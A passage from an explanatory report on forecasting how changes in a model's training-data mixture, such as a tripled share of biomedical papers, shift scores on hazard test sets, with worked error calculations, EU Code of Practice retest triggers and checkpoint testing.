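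The proxies should also include some mixtures with far more specialized text than the developer plans to use, because a smooth law fitted only to mixtures below a critical proportion would not predict a sudden gain above it. The forecast would still cover only the training stages included in the fit. A new midtraining mixture needs its own proxies, and new reinforcement learning tasks need a separate review.

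### How large a change the forecast can detect

In the invented code example, a share of 10 percent gives a loss of 2.03. For code, the joint and additive laws had average errors of about 2.5 and 1.2 percent when researchers extrapolated them to larger models. Here those errors would be 0.051 and 0.024. To find the share at which the predicted fall in loss equals the larger error, subtract the error from the reducible loss of 1.033 and solve for *r*:

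$$r = -\frac{1}{1.5}\,\ln\frac{1.033 - 0.051}{1.2} = 0.134$$

The share of code must therefore rise from 10 to about 13.4 percent before the predicted change exceeds the error. The table shows the same calculation for other starting shares.

| Starting share | Share needed with a 1.2% error | Share needed with a 2.5% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 4.1% |
| 10% | 11.6% | 13.4% |
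| 40% | 42.0% | 44.3% |

An assessor can use the forecast to detect a modest change in a large domain's share, but a domain that starts at 0.3 percent has to grow at least sixfold before the change is detectable. Hazardous domains are probably closer to the top of the table, where the choice of formula matters more than the measured errors. Tripling the share from 1 to 3 percent lowers the loss by 0.035 under the exponential law but by 0.30 under the additive law from the earlier example, even though the two laws agree at 10 and 40 percent.

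The errors partly cancel when the assessor compares two mixtures. If each forecast has a typical error *σ* and the two errors have a correlation *ρ*, the typical error of the difference is

$$\sigma_{\text{diff}} = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

With a correlation of 0.9, the error falls from 0.051 to 0.023, and raising the share from 10 to 11.5 percent is enough to exceed it. With no correlation, the error grows to 0.072, and the share has to reach 14.8 percent. The figure of 13.4 percent corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. The errors for two similar mixtures are probably highly correlated, but a developer could check by comparing pairs of its own earlier models.

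The safer way to set the limit for a new assessment is to decide the largest fall in loss that can be ignored, then subtract the possible forecast error. Waiting until a change is clearly detectable would mean treating an uncertain forecast as a reassuring one. Suppose an assessor can ignore a fall of up to 0.08 and the forecast may be off by 0.05. The assessor should then retest whenever the predicted fall exceeds 0.03. In the code example, that happens at a share of 12.0 percent, whereas waiting for a predicted fall of 0.08 would allow the share to reach 15.4 percent. If the possible error is larger than the fall the assessor can ignore, the forecast can't justify skipping a test.

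### Data changes as a reason to retest

Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), developers of the most advanced models run quick evaluations at chosen trigger points throughout a model's life. The code suggests defining these points by time, training compute, development stage, user access, the compute a model uses to answer, or what the model can do in its environment, such as using tools. It doesn't list a change in training data as an example, but developers may add one.

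The table shows how several kinds of trigger would work for the June model, which has the same size and token count as the March model but three times the share of biomedical papers.

| Trigger | Would it lead to a new test? | Earliest time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute above the previous model's | No | – |
| Six months since the last test | No | – |
| A benchmark score above a set level | Only if the benchmark covers biology | During training |
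| Planned release of a new model | Yes | Before release |
| Predicted shift on a virology test set | If it exceeds the limit | Before training |

The code requires signatories to complete a full risk assessment before they put a new model on the market, but it lets them reuse any parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". Someone then has to decide whether March's virology result still applies to the June model, and a forecast based on the mixture would be useful evidence.

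Two other provisions come close to a data trigger. Developers must tell the AI Office how a model's training data differs from that of their other models on the market. They must also list the foreseeable conditions under which their argument that the model is safe would no longer hold, and update their report if one occurs. A developer could list a large predicted shift on a hazard test set as one of those conditions, which would create a data trigger without changing the code. The rules for the public summary list new training data as a reason to update the summary, but they don't require a new test.

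### Testing checkpoints instead

An assessor with access to the new model could test its checkpoints during training instead of forecasting. This avoids errors from the mixing law and from extrapolating from small models. A direct test is much better evidence than a forecast for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

The forecast's main advantage is that it is available before training starts. A developer that expects a large gain in virology can strengthen its security or change the mixture, and the assessor can recruit specialists and write harder questions. Outside assessors often have little time with a finished model, so knowing which tests are most likely to give a new result could help them decide what to run first.

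Even an assessor who doesn't trust mixing laws would benefit from seeing the data plan, because it shows when to test. The smaller Olmo 3 model gained more in mathematics during its short midtraining stage than in all of pretraining. Tests spaced evenly through pretraining would have missed that jump. An assessor who knew the mixture was about to change could have tested just before and after.

An assessor can also use checkpoints to see whether a forecast is going wrong. If the developer kept the March model's checkpoints and both models used the same architecture and learning-rate schedule, the assessor could compare their losses on the virology test set after the same number of tokens. Suppose the June model's loss was forecast to be 0.03 lower than the March model's, but it is already 0.10 lower after a tenth of the training. Either the law is wrong for this test set or the data differs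 from what the developer described. Either way, the assessor should test the model without waiting for the run to finish.
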